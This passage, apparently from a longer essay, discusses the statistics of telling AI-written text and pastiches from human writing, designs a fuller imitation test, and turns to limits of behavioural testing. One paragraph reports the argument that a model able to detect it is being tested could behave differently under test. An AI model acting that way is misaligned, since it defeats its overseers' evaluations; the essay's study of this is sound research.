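Suppose an author ends a paragraph with a question in 20% of passages, and an imitator does so in 30%. A reader who knows these figures but sees no other difference should answer "imitator" if a passage has a paragraph that ends with a question and "author" if it doesn't. The reader will then be right about 80% of the author's passages and 30% of the imitator's, or 55% overall.

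With 100 independent passages from one source, the reader can count how many have the habit. The count will typically be about 20 for the author and about 30 for the imitator, and the best rule is to answer "author" if it is 24 or fewer.

| Passages from the same source | Accuracy using this habit alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 400 | 99% |

Real passages are rarely independent, because a writer may use many questions in one book and few in the next. If ρ is the correlation between passages from the same source, n passages are worth only

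n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating how common the habit is. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 passages are worth about 17, and accuracy falls from 88% to about 68%. A hundred passages from several books are therefore more useful than a hundred from one chapter.

### Will AI text stay detectable?

In 2023 two groups drew opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, considered how often a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human one. This is the same as its success rate when it sees one text of each kind and must pick the AI one. They proved that the rate is at most

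1/2 + D − D²/2

"Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?" (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can distinguish AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two sources, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a detector given one text from each source can pick out the AI text at most 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the distance to shrink as models improved, which would make even the best detector unreliable. Their theorem applies to any two sources, including one person and a model trained to mimic that person.

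The theorem is sound, but the expectation about D is harder to support. There are too many possible texts to measure how often each occurs, so Sadasivan and colleagues merged tokens into five groups and compared short sequences of these groups. The estimated distance between GPT-2's output and human web text fell as the model got larger, but this trend is only suggestive because merging tokens can hide differences.

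Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, a different team from Chakrabarty's, replied a month later in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They pointed out that an investigator who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read many of its posts. Unless the two sources are identical, D for a collection of independent texts approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of texts needed is roughly proportional to 1/D², so halving D quadruples the number.

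In one of their experiments, a simple classifier scored 73% on the same measure when given one text and 97% when given two. Under the bell-curve model used for the Dennett quiz, a second text would raise 73% only to about 81%, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the increase.

The two results are compatible, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both. They matter in different situations, since a teacher with one student essay can't collect a hundred more, while a platform investigating a bot can often collect that many samples.

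Ordinary assistant text has not become harder to detect since then. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI and flagged almost no human ones, so D is at least about 0.97 for that collection. Detection has also improved as models have become more capable. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both the wording and the content of a document correctly 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 91% of the time. D may still shrink as predicted for models trained only to match human text, but assistants are not trained that way.

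Edited text is harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts that people had written and a model had lightly edited. Detectors caught fewer than 4% of abstracts that a model had rewritten and a tool for disguising AI text had then processed. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about human editing and about how people use detectors. D describes two particular sources, and "AI text" is not a single source, so a useful result has to specify the model, the prompt and any editing.

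### A better test of a pastiche

A better test would combine the strengths of the earlier experiments, each of which left out something important. It would start with a living author who supplies pages that nobody else has read. Leaving a published book out of fine-tuning is not enough, because it may have been in the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books left out of fine-tuning. With 100 attempts per excerpt, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

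The author should have written the pages without AI and before hearing about the test. Dennett knew that readers would see his answers beside a machine's, which may have affected how he wrote them. The pages should also be as polished as the published books, unlike Vara's drafts.

A model tested against unpublished pages can still copy sentences from the author's earlier books, so the test also needs a check for copying. Liu and colleagues calculated the share of a book's words that fell within reproduced stretches of at least five words, after removing phrases already in the prompt. For a pastiche, the natural measure is the share of the imitation's words that fall within stretches copied from earlier books. The check should cover all the author's books and a large collection of books by other writers. Fine-tuned models often reproduced a different part of a book from the one requested,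 and one excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

Short matches are common even when a model has memorised little text. GPT-4o without fine-tuning reproduced about 7% of the test books by this measure, but no stretch longer than 26 words. The author's new pages will also share phrases with the old books, so it is fair to judge the model's overlap against the author's.

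A skilled human imitator would provide a second baseline. If readers pick the author over the model 65% of the time, the model may be poor or the author may be easy to recognise. If they also pick the author over the human imitator 65% of the time, the model imitates the author about as well as that person does. The human should have the same books as the model, time to read them, and a bonus for each reader fooled. The model's imitations are cheap. In the fifty-author experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning and 100,000 words of output, while each human passage cost $75.

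The readers should include people who know the author well and people who don't, and each group should include experienced and inexperienced readers of AI text. Short tests would sort readers into these groups better than self-ratings, because confident readers in the article experiment did barely better than chance. If only readers who know the author succeed, the imitation probably contains mistakes about that author, such as wrong slang or an opinion the author has dropped. If only readers who know AI writing succeed, the model has probably kept some of an assistant's habits. A frontier model should also judge the passages, since it might notice differences that all the people miss.

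In one arm of the experiment, the model and the human imitator would receive an outline of the author's pages. In the other, they would receive only the premise and decide what happens. If readers distinguish the model's pages from the author's no better than chance in the first arm, but do so correctly 70% of the time in the second, the model can reproduce the author's wording but not the author's choice of events. Drawing that conclusion would require the human imitator's results, because a person may find it just as hard to invent content in another writer's manner.

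Readers should see several passages from the same source and judge after each one whether the author or the AI wrote them. If their accuracy rises steadily, they are probably noticing habits that appear more often in one source than in the other. The test could also include a few whole chapters, because pacing and plot hardly show in 400 words. The researchers should decide in advance how to choose passages, such as by keeping the first output of the right length, so that nobody can select the best imitations.

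Finally, identity, fidelity and quality should each be judged by a separate group of readers. The experiments with swapped labels suggest that readers who have just guessed that a machine wrote a passage may like it less, so those judging quality shouldn't hear about AI. Those judging fidelity need some of the author's published pages for comparison, and those judging identity need to know how often the author's own text will appear.

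### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose readers choose between two texts, and the researchers want to tell a true accuracy of 60% from guessing. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of independent judgments required is

n = [(1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the true accuracy were 70%, 47 judgments would be enough, but if it were 55%, the researchers would need about 780.

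Comparing two arms takes more judgments, because both scores are uncertain. The researchers would need about 388 judgments in each arm to tell a score of 60% in one from 50% in the other. Four groups of readers, two content arms and two imitators make 16 combinations, so the identity question would need about 6,200 judgments in total.

Judgments by the same reader are likely to be correlated, so the test needs more of them. If each reader makes 20 judgments and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number needed nearly doubles, to about 12,100 judgments by some 600 readers. That is close to the size of the fifty-author experiment. About half of the 600 readers would have to know the author. Even the Dennett quiz attracted little more than 200 such readers, so researchers studying less popular authors would have to combine results from several of them.

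The number of passages matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose judgments of the same passage have a correlation of 0.1. Then 200 judgments spread evenly over four passages give only as much information as 34 independent judgments, while 200 spread over a hundred passages give as much as 182. So adding hundreds of readers to Vara's test would have helped little.

A null result also needs a confidence interval. If readers get 97 of 194 answers right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 43% to 57%. Even a much narrower interval would apply only to readers like those tested.

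### From resemblance to behaviour

Researchers could use much the same test on a system trained to imitate an expert, such as a doctor. Another doctor would take the place of the human imitator. In one arm, the system would write up a diagnosis the imitated doctor had already made, and in the other it would make the diagnosis itself. But a system that decides much as the doctor would for most patients could still be dangerous for a few.

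Suppose one patient in a thousand has a rare condition, and the system treats these patients completely differently from how the doctor would but treats everyone else the same way. D is then 0.001 over all patients, though it is 1 among those with the condition. Given a single case drawn from all patients, the best possible judge would be right 50.05% of the time. Even with 100 cases from the same source, the judge would be right only about 55% of the time, because about nine times in ten no patient in the set has the condition.

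Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a more general version of this argument about testing whether language models follow the intended rules. A finite test covers only some possible interactions. Two models can produce exactly the same distribution of results on those interactions and behave differently elsewhere, so the test can't determine which one the developers have. The problem is worse if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, because it can then behave differently during a test even on the same task. Santos-Grueiro still considers such tests useful for finding failures and showing how a model behaves within the tested range.

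Longer questioning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mitropolsky and colleagues define a perfect imitator as one that stays close to its target in every possible context, and point out that nobody can test this because there may be infinitely many contexts. They also describe an agent whose copies all know a password. An imitator that has never met the agent could match it in every ordinary exchange but fail when the judge asked for the password.

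One serious reply is that imitation can generalise well beyond the training data. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies programs for telling a model's continuations of a document from the real ones by looking at the next k tokens. If such a program flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones by a margin a, modifying the model to make the flagged continuations less likely can lower the training loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. So if a somewhat larger model can't lower the loss by that much, no program up to a certain size can achieve a margin of a.

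The result is impressive because it covers documents the model has not seen and doesn't require anyone to specify which patterns the program might look for. The required model size also doesn't grow with the length of the document. If a small program can check whether a calculation is correct, and the training documents contain correct calculations, a model with a low enough loss must usually calculate correctly.

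Cao and Vempala prove the guarantee only for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models, and they assume that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The improvements in loss can also be tiny, such as 0.000025 nats per token for a margin of 0.1 and 100 tokens.

More importantly for the doctor, the guarantee holds only on average over documents like those in the training data. A model that satisfies it with a margin of 0.01 could still be completely wrong on 1% of them. The proof therefore gives good reason to expect sound behaviour on new but typical cases, but much weaker reason to expect it on rare cases or on kinds of case missing from the training data.

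DeepSeek's distilled models support the reply, since they solved competition problems that were not among their examples. But researchers had to check the answers to know this. People can be misled if they judge by resemblance alone, as were the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT. A system trained to reproduce answers that raters approve needs the same check, because raters may have approved some answers for sounding right.

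For the doctor's imitator, this means tracking patients' outcomes and deliberately collecting rare cases. Testers would need about 3,000 unselected patients to have a 95% chance of including one with the rare condition. If they instead select 59 patients who have it and the system treats all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such patients is below 5%. A rate of 5% may still be far too high, and the calculation applies only to a condition the testers thought to include.

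Another approach is to have the system ask for help in cases the testers didn't foresee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and consults the demonstrator the rest of the time. Suppose the demonstrator is a doctor, and one plausible model gives surgery a probability of 70% and drugs 30%, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator would choose surgery 40% of the time and drugs 30% of the time, and would ask the doctor the other 30% of the time.

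Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help soon become rare, and that events which would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely. Their guarantee requires that the true demonstrator be among the models the imitator considers and that someone be available to answer its requests. It covers only harm the demonstrator would have avoided, so the imitator can still repeat the demonstrator's mistakes.
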